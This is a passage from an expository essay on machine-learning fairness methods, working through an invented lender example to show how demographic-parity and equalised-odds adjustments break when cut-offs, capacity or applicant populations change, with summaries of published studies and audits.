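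A score alone isn't enough either if the deployer wants to satisfy a fairness criterion. Scantamburlo and colleagues conclude that, for the common criteria, the developer must also report how well the model performs and, for each group, how many people have each score and what share of them have the positive outcome. The deployer must first tell the developer which outcome to predict and which groups to distinguish. For the invented lender, the table of applicants in the first section contains all of this group information, so anyone with the table can work out both groups' approval rates at any cut-off before deciding on any applications.

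Training-time adjustments require more coordination. The deployer has to tell the developer which fairness criterion it wants and, for methods that change the training objective, which decision rule it will use. It can then no longer change that rule after delivery. Scantamburlo and colleagues think this is unrealistic in many cases. It would seriously restrict a lender whose costs change with interest rates.

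### An adjustment that works at one cut-off

If the developer knows the cut-off, the scores only have to be right near it, because an error far from the cut-off doesn't change any decision. The same is true of a fairness adjustment. Suppose the developer assumes a cut-off of 0.6 and reaches parity by raising the scores of the 120 people in group B's 0.5 band to 0.65. All other scores stay the same. The result depends on who uses the model:

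| Deployer's cut-off | Group A approved | Group B approved | Loans | Gap | Gap without the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30% | 10% | 220 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 0.66 | 60% | 30% | 480 | 30 points | 30 points |
| 0.6 | 60% | 60% | 600 | none | 30 points |
| 0.4 | 80% | 60% | 720 | 20 points | 20 points |

At cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.4, the lenders approve the same people as they would with the original model. The adjustment changes decisions only for a lender whose cut-off lies between the old score of 0.5 and the new score of 0.65. A developer who tests the model at the usual software default of 0.5 would also find perfect parity, and would have no reason to expect a 30-point gap at 0.66.

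Adding 0.2 to every score in group B, as in the previous section, would have given parity at all four of these cut-offs, because it moves every band and not only the one that matters at 0.6. An adjustment that changes more people's scores can therefore give parity over a wider range of cut-offs, but then more of the scores stop matching the repayment rates.

Goethals and colleagues examined this with real data in *Resource-constrained Fairness*. They applied three methods from AIF360 to the Adult dataset: the disparate impact remover, adversarial debiasing and the meta fair classifier. They varied the cut-off and plotted each method's demographic parity against its selection rate, marking the default cut-off with a dot. They write that "fairness oscillates wildly" along these curves, and that the methods may break down when a deployer needs a different selection rate.

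The gap has to disappear as the selection rate approaches 0% or 100%, which explains some of this movement but not why the curves rise and fall in between. The gap also moves under the disparate impact remover and adversarial debiasing, which is somewhat surprising because neither aims at a particular cut-off. If they fully removed the information about people's groups, parity would hold at every cut-off. The curves cover only one dataset, but they suggest that the gap at the default cut-off is a poor guide to the gap at other cut-offs.

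A different cut-off may change which group is favoured. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), a language model rated job applicants, and the researchers compared selection rates with the cut-off set at 3, 4 and 5. At 3 the racial groups had nearly equal selection rates. At 4 the model favoured White applicants, and at 5 it favoured Black and Hispanic applicants. The estimates at 5 are imprecise, so that reversal could be noise, and the models are now old. Still, with the same model and the same applicants, an audit would find a smaller racial gap at an employer that interviews everyone rated 3 or higher than at one that requires a 4.

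### A fixed number of places

A deployer with a fixed number of places works down the ranking until the places run out, so the number of places determines its cut-off. A lender using the model that lifts group B's 0.5 band to 0.65 would approve 60% of each group if it had money for 600 loans. With money for only 480 loans, the number it made before the adjustment, it would approve the 220 people who score 0.9 and the 260 who score 0.7. These are the same people it approved before, so the adjustment would have no effect and the gap between the groups' approval rates would again be 30 points. With money for 720 loans, the lender would approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B.

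This model gives parity only at 600 loans, unless everybody or nobody is approved. Parity is therefore harder to reach with a capacity limit than with a cut-off, since any cut-off from 0.5 to just under 0.65 would give it.

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies a deployer with limited capacity, a public college in Ontario. Colleges like this one buy systems that flag students who seem unlikely to finish their programmes, so that advisers can contact them. The researchers couldn't experiment on the college's own system, so they trained a replica on the college's student records. They treated the replica as a vendor's product, which meant they could adjust its outputs but not the model.

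At its normal cut-off, the replica flagged 24% of domestic students and 8% of international students. That was about 18% of everyone in the test data, within the 8% to 25% that McConvey and colleagues consider realistic for the college's advisers. One of the six methods they tested sets a separate cut-off for each group, so that the system predicts success for about half of each. With this method, the replica flagged 53% of domestic students and 56% of international students, which nearly closed the gap but tripled the number of students flagged.

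The advisers could contact fewer than half of the students on that list. If they contacted the highest-risk students first and stopped at 18% of all students, they would reach exactly the students the unadjusted system had flagged, and the 16-point gap would return. Contacting students at random would preserve parity but ignore the predictions for everyone on the list.

This shows what can happen when whoever sets the target ignores advisers' capacity. It doesn't show that parity requires more advisers, because McConvey and colleagues chose the target of one half themselves and could have aimed to flag 18% of each group using the same scores.

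Another method, which aims for equalised odds while keeping accuracy above a minimum, had the opposite problem when applied to gender. The share of women flagged fell from 12% to 4%, and the share of men from 23% to 9%. This more than halved the gap but left only about 6% of students on the list, so some advisers would have had free time. Among students who didn't complete their programmes, the share the system missed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. The method levelled down even though the college had the capacity to help more people.

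### When different people apply

An adjustment can also stop working when the cut-offs stay the same but the applicants change. Suppose the lender keeps its original scores and reaches parity with separate cut-offs, 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. The next year, group B's applicants have the same mix of scores as group A's, and applicants with a given score still repay as often as before. The lender now approves 60% of group A and 80% of group B, or 68% overall, so it makes 680 loans instead of the 600 it planned. A single cut-off of 0.6 would now give parity, so the whole 20-point gap comes from the fairness adjustment.

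The lender could avoid this by fixing the share of each group it approves instead of each group's cut-off. If it approves the top-scoring 60% of each group, it makes 600 loans whatever the scores are. Goethals and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem in their experiments, because cut-offs chosen on one part of a dataset don't select exactly the same proportion of another part. To use exactly the available places, they carried over each group's share of the places instead of the cut-offs. But fixing shares requires having all the applications at once. A lender that decides on each application as it arrives still needs a cut-off, and has to keep updating it.

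Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analyse a different kind of change, in which base rates shift, possibly by different amounts in each group. But within each group, people who repay still look like earlier repayers, and people who default still look like earlier defaulters. If the cut-offs stay fixed, each group's true and false positive rates stay the same, so a model that satisfied equalised odds or equal opportunity before the change still satisfies it afterwards.

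Demographic parity doesn't have this protection, because a group's selection rate depends on its base rate $\pi_g$:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid G=g)=\pi_g\,\text{TPR}_g+(1-\pi_g)\,\text{FPR}_g$$

When a group's base rate changes by one percentage point, its selection rate changes by $\text{TPR}_g-\text{FPR}_g$ points. With the lender's separate cut-offs, the change is 0.46 points for group A and 0.42 for group B. If group B's base rate falls from 46% to 36% and group A's stays the same, group B's approval rate falls from 60% to 55.8%. If both base rates fall, parity will hold only if group B's falls about 1.1 times as many points as group A's, which would be a coincidence. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model that distinguishes positive from negative cases generally can't satisfy parity both before and after such a change.

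(They also remark that parity is safe if the base rates change by the same proportion in every group, but their formula doesn't support this. If both of the lender's base rates fell by a fifth, it would approve about 54% of group A and 56% of group B.)

The drift in this example is fairly small. A 10-point fall in one group's base rate opens a gap of about 4 points, whereas moving the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.66 opened a gap of 30 points. This is partly because the invented lender has so few score bands.

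Equalised odds is also less robust than it might seem from the theorem, which applies only if the deployer keeps the same cut-offs. After base rates fall, the old scores are too high. A lender that corrects them and then applies its usual break-even point has in effect moved its cut-offs. The number of people selected also changes. The score-based version of equalised odds described earlier approved 640 of the lender's applicants, but it would approve about 598 if both base rates fell by 10 points.

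To restore parity and correct the scores, the deployer needs to know the new base rates, but a lender may have to wait years to see who repays. Asiaee and Aryan show that it doesn't have to wait if their assumption holds. With one of the estimation methods they suggest, the lender can solve the equation above for the base rate:

$$\pi_g=\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1\mid G=g)-\text{FPR}_g}{\text{TPR}_g-\text{FPR}_g}$$

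If the lender sees that 55.8% of group B now scores above the cut-off, it can infer that the base rate has fallen to 36%. It can then correct the scores and choose new cut-offs.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the applicants change in some other way. In the earlier example, where group B took on group A's mix of scores, 80% of group B scored above the cut-off. The equation would give a base rate of 94%, but the true figure is 62%. The lender can't tell from the approval rate alone which kind of change has taken place.

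Base rates can differ widely between places that use the same tool. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, describe the Public Safety Assessment, which informs pretrial detention in the United States. Its developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some jurisdictions that use the tool, the base rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in that data, so the standard risk thresholds led to too many people being detained. This case doesn't involve a fairness adjustment, but cut-offs set separately for each group on the same national data would have had the same problem.

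Fairness adjustments are often evaluated, but studies that fit one on one population and test it on another are harder to find. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer in eight evaluations, in areas ranging from criminal justice to agricultural lending. The tool improved parity in 9 of the 14 cases where the original gap was above 20 points, and worsened it in 3 of the 4 cases where the gap was below 5 points. But Narla fitted new cut-offs for each dataset, so the results show how consistently the method works, not whether cut-offs fitted to one dataset work on another. Narla also simulated drift after deployment, but assumed rather than measured that each gap would move 60% of the way back to its original size.

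One of Narla's checks does bear on the question. The main experiments fitted the cut-offs on the models' training data. All five failures among the cases with large gaps became improvements when Narla either excluded very small groups or fitted the cut-offs on data the model hadn't seen. Models tend to be overconfident about their training data, so cut-offs fitted on it can miss parity even for new people from the same population.

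The limits auditors use to decide whether a system is unfair have a similar weakness. In simulations for *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026), the same limit wrongly flagged 5% of one kind of fair city and 21% of another kind, in which outcomes clustered for harmless reasons.

### Hiring tools and their clients

Some of the best evidence on one developer with many deployers comes from pymetrics, which scored job applicants on how they played a set of online games. It trained models for its clients' positions using the results of people already in those roles. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe their 2020 audit of the company's code and data. Pymetrics paid for the audit, but the contract let the auditors publish unfavourable results.

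Pymetrics sorted applicants into "highly recommended", "recommended" and "not recommended". The boundaries were usually at the 50th and 70th percentiles, but the company could change them for each client. Wilson and colleagues point out that a group's pass rate can vary with the cut-off. According to the company's documentation, it tested every model at both percentiles before release, to check that the lowest group pass rate was at least 80% of the highest. The auditors confirmed that the code applied this 80% rule.

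An employer that interviewed only the top 10% would be using a cut-off that the standard test didn't cover. (The company may have tested other cut-offs for some clients. One client had asked for extensive changes to the fairness tests, and the auditors made no claims about customised models.)

The test data also usually came from more than 10,000 earlier players, in equal proportions from each protected group, instead of from the client's own applicants. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), a review of 18 vendors, had warned about this. A tool that shows no disparity among recent graduates applying for sales jobs in Michigan may still show one among high school dropouts applying for warehouse jobs in New York.

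*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later used the company's records of real applicants, covering about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from the end of 2018 to the end of 2022. With all positions pooled, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the 0.8 test.

Pooling the positions hid gaps in individual ones, much as testing at one cut-off can hide a gap at another. In 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data, Black applicants were recommended at less than 80% of the rate of the most favoured group, and the difference was too large to put down to chance. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

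If pymetrics tested all these models before release, as it said, some models that passed on the test data failed on real applicants. The most likely reason is that the applicants differed from the test population. The company also required only a ratio of 0.8, so a model that barely passed could fail after a small change. But Bommasani and colleagues didn't set out to identify the cause, and about 60% of applicants hadn't reported their race, so other explanations are possible.

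The study counts an applicant as rejected if their score is below 0.5. According to the study, some clients split the recommended applicants into two levels, and others used five tiers. This doesn't affect the count of people who weren't recommended. But for an employer that interviews only people in the top tier, the relevant cut-off is higher, and the gap there could be larger or smaller.

The models recommended 58% of applicants per position on average, although the standard boundary was the 50th percentile, probably because real applicants scored higher than the people pymetrics had used to set its percentiles. Closing the gaps between groups would have raised the selection rate a little further. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that recommending Black and Asian applicants at the most favoured group's rate, in the positions that disadvantaged them, would have added 11,513 recommendations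 for Black applicants and 29,320 for Asian applicants. That is less than 2% of all the recommendations the models made, but the employers would have had to find time to consider them.

There is less public evidence about credit models. Wang and colleagues quote a promise by Upstart, which develops a model for loan decisions, that "future versions of the model will continue to be fair". If fairness means equal approval rates, a developer can keep that promise only if it controls the cut-off and the applicants don't change much.

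## Methods that aim for parity at every cut-off

A developer who doesn't control the cut-off can try to give both groups the same distribution of scores, so that any cut-off selects the same share of each. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues call this "strong demographic parity" in *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019).

The earlier shift of the lender's scores comes close to it. Adding 0.2 to every group B score, up to a maximum of 1, gives equal approval rates at the cut-offs of all three lenders from the previous section:

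| Cut-off | Approved in each group | Total loans | Extra loans, all to group B | Repayment rate on extra loans | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30% | 300 | 80 | 70% | 800 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 600 | 120 | 50% | 1,200 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 800 | 80 | 30% | 800 |

(The last column compares each lender's profit with what it would earn using the unadjusted scores. For the lender at 0.8, this includes the return on its alternative investment.)

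Because of the miscalibration, each of the three lenders loses an average of 10 on every extra loan.

### Measuring the gap across cut-offs

Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, average the gap between the groups over all cut-offs from 0 to 1:

$$U_\gamma=\int_0^1\big|\gamma_A(t)-\gamma_B(t)\big|\,dt$$

Here $\gamma_g(t)$ is group $g$'s selection rate, true positive rate or false positive rate at cut-off $t$. A model satisfies distributional parity for the chosen rate if $U_\gamma=0$.

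With the lender's unadjusted scores, the gap in selection rates is 30 points at cut-offs between 0.5 and 0.7, 20 points between 0.3 and 0.5 and between 0.7 and 0.9, and 10 points between 0.1 and 0.3. The average gap over all cut-offs is 16 points before the shift and 3 points after it. The only gaps are then 10 points each, at cut-offs between 0.1 and 0.3 and above 0.9.

For selection rates, this average is the same as the area between the groups' cumulative score distributions, one of two measures proposed by Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*. The other is the area between the densities:

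$$\text{ABCC}=\int_0^1|F_A(x)-F_B(x)|\,dx\qquad \text{ABPC}=\int_0^1|f_A(x)-f_B(x)|\,dx$$

$F_g(x)$ is the share of group $g$ with a score of at most $x$, and $f_g$ is the density of the group's scores. ABCC ranges from 0 to 1 and ABPC from 0 to 2. Both are zero only if the groups' score distributions are identical.

ABCC also equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance one group's scores must move to match the other's. ABPC measures only how much the distributions overlap. If the lender added 0.19 to group B's scores instead of 0.2, no score would occur in both groups, and ABPC would jump from 0.4 to its maximum of 2. ABCC would rise only from 0.03 to 0.037. In practice, researchers smooth the densities first, which makes ABPC less erratic. De Vos and colleagues prefer ABCC for allocating resources, because small differences in score are less likely to affect decisions.

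Comparing only average scores can miss a large disparity. *Achieving Group Fairness through Independence in Predictive Process Monitoring* (Peeperkorn and De Vos, 2024) gives a constructed example in which two groups have the same average score, but ABPC is 2 and ABCC is 0.26.

One weakness of ABCC is that it depends on the scale of the scores. If the lender halved everyone's score, ABCC would fall from 0.16 to 0.08, but a lender with money for 480 loans would still approve the same people, with the same 30-point gap. ABPC doesn't change when the same reversible transformation is applied to every score.

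An average can also hide a large gap at the one cut-off a deployer uses. *Metrizing Fairness* (Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, 2022) describes a stricter standard, the Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest gap at any cut-off. For the lender's unadjusted scores, this distance is 30 points.

Han and colleagues prove that ABCC, the average gap over all cut-offs, is at least the difference between the groups' average scores. If a model is calibrated within both groups, each group's average score equals its base rate. The lender's base rates differ by 0.16, so no such model can have an ABCC below 0.16, which is already the unadjusted model's value.

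### Repairing scores with optimal transport

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues change the scores of a finished model in four steps.

1. Collect the model's scores for a sample of people and estimate each group's distribution. This step needs everyone's group but not their outcomes.
2. Construct a common target distribution. At each percentile, the target is the average of the two groups' scores, weighted by group size. This average distribution is called a Wasserstein barycentre.
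3. Give each person the target score at their percentile within their own group.
4. Optionally, move each score only part of the way to its target.

For someone in group A with score $s$, the target is

$$T_A(s)=w_A\,s+w_B\,F_B^{-1}\big(F_A(s)\big)$$

where $F_B^{-1}$ gives the group B score at a given percentile. The lender's targets are:

| Position within group | Original score, group A | Original score, group B | Target |
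|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Next 20% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.82 |
| Next 30% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Next 20% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Next 10% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Bottom 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

(The theory assumes that nobody shares a score. The lender has to break ties by lottery.)

Parity now holds at every cut-off, but the number of loans still depends on where the cut-off falls relative to the new scores. The lender makes 600 loans at a cut-off of 0.6 and 300 at 0.65. With the original scores, it would have made 480 at either cut-off.

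Unlike the shift of 0.2, this repair keeps the scores calibrated for the two groups combined. At a score of 0.62, 126 of 180 people in group A and 60 of 120 in group B repay, which is 62% overall. This works for any scores that start out calibrated within each group, because each target score weights the groups by their shares of the people who receive it. But at 0.62 the repayment rate is still 70% in A and 50% in B, so, as with pooled recalibration, the scores are calibrated only for this mix of groups.

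The barycentre is the target that minimises the average squared change in scores, although Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues describe it as minimising the average absolute change, which it does not. For the lender, moving both groups to the barycentre changes scores by 0.077 on average, whereas moving only group B onto group A's distribution changes them by 0.064. With two groups of unequal size, leaving the larger group alone always gives the smallest average absolute change. As with the disparate impact remover, the choice of target affects the number of loans. At a cut-off of 0.65, the lender would make 600 loans if group B moved onto group A's distribution, twice as many as with the barycentre.

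Partial repair uses a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$s_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,s+\lambda\,T_g(s)$$

Repairing the scores half-way halves the average gap in selection rates, from 16 points to 8 for the lender. But group A's scores of 0.7 become 0.66 and group B's scores of 0.5 become 0.56, so with a cut-off of 0.6 the lender still approves 60% of one group and 30% of the other. Partial repair narrows the range of cut-offs that give a 30-point gap, but this lender's cut-off is still in that range.

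For true or false positive rates, full repair usually goes too far or not far enough, so the method searches for the best $\lambda$. It estimates $U_\gamma$ at 100 randomly chosen cut-offs, using data on people with known outcomes. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues prove that $U_\gamma$ is a convex function of $\lambda$, so the search can't get stuck at a value that is only locally best.

They tested this on two income-prediction tasks. The first uses a newer census dataset with race as the protected attribute and a logistic regression model. The second uses Adult with sex and a support vector machine, another standard type of classifier. Averages over ten trials, with gaps in percentage points, were:

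| Task and criterion | Average gap, before → after | Largest gap, before → after | AUC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, true positive rate | 21.9 → 2.5 | 43.0 → 6.8 | 0.834 → 0.816 |
| Race, equalised odds | 14.2 → 2.1 | 29.9 → 5.5 | 0.834 → 0.816 |
| Sex, true positive rate | 6.5 → 1.4 | 11.4 → 4.2 | 0.884 → 0.882 |
| Sex, equalised odds | 3.5 → 3.2 | 7.7 → 7.9 | 0.884 → 0.882 |

On the race task, the best $\lambda$ was about 0.73 for true positive rates and 0.75 for equalised odds, and both gave large reductions in disparity for a small loss of AUC. On the sex task, the change in equalised odds was well within the variation between trials. The convexity proof guarantees the best $\lambda$, but even that may achieve very little.

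I'd treat the equalised odds rows with some caution.

The paper defines its equalised odds measure as the sum of the false negative and false positive rates, so two groups can look equal when one has fewer of one error and more of the other. At a cut-off of 0.6, the unadjusted lender's groups differ by 27 points in true positive rates and 19 points in false positive rates, but by only 9 points in this sum.

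### Penalising the gap during training

A developer who controls the training can add the distance between the groups' score distributions to the training loss. Peeperkorn and De Vos minimise

$$L=(1-\eta)\,L_Y+\eta\,W(S_A,S_B)$$

where $L_Y$ is the usual prediction loss, $W$ is the Wasserstein distance and $\eta$ sets the weight of the penalty. To compute the distance, the algorithm in effect sorts each group's scores and pairs them by rank. Each training step then pulls the paired scores towards each other while $L_Y$ pulls them towards the recorded outcomes.

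Older penalties often target only the difference in average scores between groups. Han and colleagues tested one on census employment data, with sex as the protected attribute. The difference in average scores fell by 94%, but ABCC fell by only 54%, from 0.071 to 0.033. On the Adult dataset, the same kind of penalty cut the difference in average scores by 95% but ABPC by 18%.

Equalising selection rates at one cut-off can also increase the disparity at others. Jiang and colleagues shifted each group's scores to equalise selection rates at 0.5 for five age groups in a bank's marketing data. Their measure of the disparity at 0.5 fell from 0.135 to 0.018, but the disparity averaged over all cut-offs, which they sum over pairs of groups, rose from 0.61 to 1.06. Moving the scores onto a common distribution instead reduced the two measures to 0.016 and 0.062, and the error rate at 0.5 rose only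 from 9.4% to 10.0%.

A small average gap may also mean that the model selects hardly anyone. In another of Jiang and colleagues' datasets, the task is to predict which communities have high crime rates, defined as those above the 70th percentile. With a Wasserstein penalty, the disparity at a cut-off of 0.5 was zero and the error rate was 31.3%, compared with 11.6% for the unadjusted model. A model that labels every community "low crime" would do about as well. The error rate averaged over 100 cut-offs was almost the same, at 31.5%, so the penalised model probably labelled nearly every community "low crime" at nearly every cut-off. Jiang and colleagues chose their settings by the average disparity, which favours models that do this.

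### Parity only where decisions happen

Most deployers will never use most of the possible cut-offs. A company with a limited budget for retaining customers, for example, makes offers only to those most likely to leave. De Vos and colleagues therefore propose decision-centric fairness, which requires parity only above $\tau$, the lowest cut-off that the deployer might use. Their measures start the integrals at $\tau$:

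$$\text{ABCC}_\tau=\int_\tau^1|F_A(x)-F_B(x)|\,dx\qquad \text{ABPC}_\tau=\int_\tau^1|f_A(x)-f_B(x)|\,dx$$

Dividing $\text{ABCC}_\tau$ by $1-\tau$ gives the average gap in selection rates over the cut-offs in that range.

Penalising differences above $\tau$ directly didn't work well. In preliminary experiments with a version of this penalty, even a very small weight pushed everyone's score below $\tau$, where the gap is zero because the model selects nobody. De Vos and colleagues instead compare the top $k$% of each group:

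$$L=(1-\eta)\,L_Y+\eta\,W\big(S_A^{(k\%)},\,S_B^{(k\%)}\big)$$

The method first trains a model without a penalty and sets $k$ to the share of people that model scores above $\tau$. The aim is to change who is selected, but nothing in the loss fixes how many people are selected. The penalty is also only a proxy, because the top $k$% of a group may not be the people who end up above $\tau$.

They compared this with the global penalty on three datasets, always with sex as the protected attribute. Two of the datasets, a public one with 7,032 people and a proprietary one with 44,942, cover customers who might leave a company. The third is Adult. They also added bias to the public customer data by taking the people in one group who had stayed and relabelling the highest-scoring 25%, 50% or 75% as having left. They trained models with 20 penalty weights and measured precision and recall at cut-offs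 above $\tau$.

The results depended on how much bias there was and how high $\tau$ was:

- With 25% of these labels flipped, the two approaches performed similarly.
- With 50% or 75% flipped, the decision-centric penalty gave a better trade-off between performance and parity above $\tau$. Its advantage grew as $\tau$ rose from 0.5 to 0.8.
- At $\tau=0$ the two approaches are identical.

On both customer datasets, the decision-centric penalty could substantially reduce the gap with little loss of performance. On Adult, even a small penalty reduced performance, though less than the global penalty did. The proprietary data had little unfairness to remove, since the unadjusted model's average gap above $\tau=0.7$ was about 3 points. In the public data, that gap was about 20, 40 and 63 points at the three levels of bias.

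These comparisons somewhat favour the decision-centric approach, because they measure performance and fairness only above $\tau$, the region it targets. If a penalty lowers everyone's scores, measured performance also drops, even when the ranking stays the same, because fewer people are above $\tau$. De Vos and colleagues don't report how many people each model selected, so it isn't clear how much of the advantage comes from better ranking. They also flipped labels before splitting the data, so the test set contains the added bias too. Part of the measured loss of performance is therefore a failure to reproduce that bias.

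Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *FairPOT*, do something similar without retraining. Their method leaves the advantaged group's scores unchanged and moves only the top scores in the disadvantaged group onto the advantaged group's distribution. They argue that repairing everyone's scores can move them far from the originals and make them less useful. They judge fairness by whether positive cases in one group outrank negative cases in the other, so their experiments don't directly test whether selection rates are equal.

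When applied to the top 60% of the lender's group B, this method raises scores of 0.7 to 0.9 and scores of 0.5 to 0.7. Scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 stay the same. Parity then holds at every cut-off from 0.5 upwards.

Suppose the lender later gets enough money for 720 loans. The 120 extra loans all go to people with a score of 0.5, all of whom are now in group A. The lender approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, the same rates as with the unadjusted scores. A trained model might not remove everyone in group B from that part of the score range, and De Vos and colleagues didn't measure parity below $\tau$, so how much of the gap would return in practice is unknown. A deployer could choose a lower $\tau$ as a precaution, but this brings the method closer to the global approach and gives up some of its advantage.

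Decision-centric methods also put the miscalibration in the scores used for decisions, where it does the most damage. In the example, group B's scores below 0.5 remain correct, but the lender never uses them. Of the 240 people in group B whom it approves at a cut-off of 0.6, 200 have scores that are 0.2 too high. The proof that parity conflicts with calibration concerns whole distributions, so it doesn't strictly rule out calibrated scores with parity only above $\tau$. But for this lender, the best 60% of group A repay 80% of the time and the best 60% of group B repay 63% of the time. Calibrated scores could have the same distribution in these two sets only if the model got worse at identifying group A's best applicants.

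### New capacity and new applicants

Equalising whole distributions solves the capacity problem from the previous section, where raising one band of group B's scores gave parity at 600 loans but a 30-point gap at 480. With fully repaired scores and money for 480 loans, the lender approves the 300 people who score above 0.62 and draws lots for the remaining 180 loans among the 300 who score exactly 0.62. On average it approves 48% of each group. About 366 of the 480 borrowers repay, compared with 380 under the unadjusted ranking.

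De Vos and colleagues accept that separate cut-offs for each group can also achieve parity when all the applications arrive at once. They recommend their approach for organisations that decide continuously while their budgets change, because retraining a model for every new cut-off could be too expensive.

Parity also holds if the groups change size, but not if the distribution of scores within each group changes. *Wasserstein* methods fit their adjustments to a particular set of people. Liu and colleagues, for example, learn the new scores from training data and interpolate between them for everyone else.

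In the earlier case where group B's applicants come to have the same mix of scores as group A's, the unadjusted model would now give parity at every cut-off. Adding 0.2 to group B's scores used to give parity at cut-offs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If the lender keeps doing so, it will approve 30% of group A and 60% of group B at 0.8, 60% and 80% at 0.6, and 80% and 90% at 0.4.

*AdapFair* (2024) recommends strong demographic parity partly because a cut-off that gives parity in one dataset may not do so in another. But equal score distributions don't solve that problem unless someone refits the adjustment to the new population.

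Refitting to equalise selection rates is fairly easy because the lender needs only the new applicants' scores and groups, not their repayment records. But it requires enough applicants from each group to estimate the score distributions, and each refit changes the repayment chance that goes with a given repaired score. An applicant in group B with an original score of 0.5 would have a 50% chance of repaying both before and after the change in applicants, but their repaired score would fall from 0.62 to 0.5.

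## Whether to adjust the prediction or the decision

An organisation can equalise selection rates by changing people's scores, or by keeping the scores and using a different cut-off for each group. The invented lender made the same 600 loans whether it added 0.2 to every group B score or used cut-offs of 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. The case for leaving the scores alone is strong when one organisation builds the model, knows everyone's group and makes the decisions, but weaker when different organisations do these jobs.

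### Putting fairness in the cut-off

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, imagine a planner who both builds the predictive model and decides whom to admit. The planner has room for a share $C$ of the population. It wants good outcomes among the people it admits, such as repaid loans, and may value them more in one group than in another. It chooses $t(g,w)$, the chance of admission for someone in group $g$ with characteristics $w$, to solve

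$$\max_t\sum_{g,w}\psi_g\,\theta(g,w)\,t(g,w)\,P(g,w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{g,w}t(g,w)\,P(g,w)\le C$$

Here $\theta(g,w)$ is the average outcome for such people, $P(g,w)$ is their share of the population, and $\psi_g$ is the weight on group $g$. Admitting one of them is worth $\psi_g\theta(g,w)$, so the planner fills its places in descending order of this product. If the last place is worth $\kappa$, the planner admits everyone for whom

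$$\hat\theta(g,w)>\frac{\kappa}{\psi_g}$$

where $\hat\theta$ is its best estimate of $\theta$. The weights affect only the cut-off. The planner therefore wants the same predictions however much it cares about equity, and Rambachan and colleagues call this "equity irrelevance". It would give the model every input that helps, including group membership, and would put no fairness constraint on the training.

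Suppose the lender has money for 480 loans and values a repaid loan in group B at $\psi$ times one in group A. If $\psi$ is below 1.4, it approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, as it did without weights. If $\psi$ is between 1.4 and about 2.3, group B applicants with a score of 0.5 outrank group A applicants with a score of 0.7, so the lender approves 40% of group A and 60% of group B. With more score bands, the change would be gradual. In both cases the lender makes 480 loans, and the weights only affect who gets them.

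The result still holds when the records are biased. If an employer trained a model on performance reviews by supervisors who underrate Black workers, the planner would still want the most accurate prediction of those reviews. It would then use its beliefs about the supervisors to turn predicted reviews into expected productivity. It would ignore the reviews only if it believed they carried no information about productivity.

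Some of the model's assumptions are less realistic than they look. In the model, a default does no harm beyond using up a place, so the planner never has a reason to leave a place empty, although a real lender might. The planner can start from an ordinary prediction model only if there is enough data to estimate the outcome accurately for every combination of group and characteristics. Real models are often too simple for that, or have little data on one group. The developer then has to decide whose errors to reduce, and equity does matter for that decision.

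The most important assumption is that the planner makes the decisions. Rambachan and colleagues also analyse a regulator who oversees private firms, some of which want to discriminate, and who can only forbid firms to use certain inputs. They assume that people with the same characteristics have the same expected outcome in both groups. If the regulator can inspect each firm's data, training procedure and decision rule, its best policy is to ban the use of group membership and allow any other input that predicts the outcome. This ban rules out the group-specific cut-offs that were optimal for the planner. If firms disclose only their decision rules, the regulator can't tell whether a firm uses an input to predict the outcome or to screen out a group, and it does no better than it would without algorithms.

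### Decision-makers who know about the adjustment

In *Algorithmic Social Engineering*, Cowgill and Stevenson (2020) give a different reason to leave predictions alone. They apply models of strategic communication, in which one party has information and the other makes the decision. If developers alter predictions to express a policy preference, the predictions carry less information, and decision-makers who know they were altered may ignore them.

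The lender's own staff could react this way. Suppose its head office wants parity and gives everyone in group B's 0.5 band a score of 0.7. A loan officer who cares only about profit knows about the change and can see applicants' groups. Of the 200 people in group B who now score 0.7, 116 (58%) would repay. That is below the 60% break-even point, so the officer refuses them all, including the 80 whose original score was 0.7. Group B's approval rate falls from 30% to 10%.

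If head office instead adds 0.2 to every score in group B, the officer can subtract it and make the original 480 loans, so the adjustment is harmless but has no effect.

The argument depends on the officer knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Suppose the officer can't see groups, and head office has raised the 0.5 band to 0.7. The officer then knows only that 242 of the 380 applicants with a score of 0.7 (64%) would repay, so approving them is still profitable on average. The officer approves 60% of each group, even though nobody has concealed the adjustment. Cowgill and Stevenson are thinking of judges, who meet the defendants and would usually know their race.

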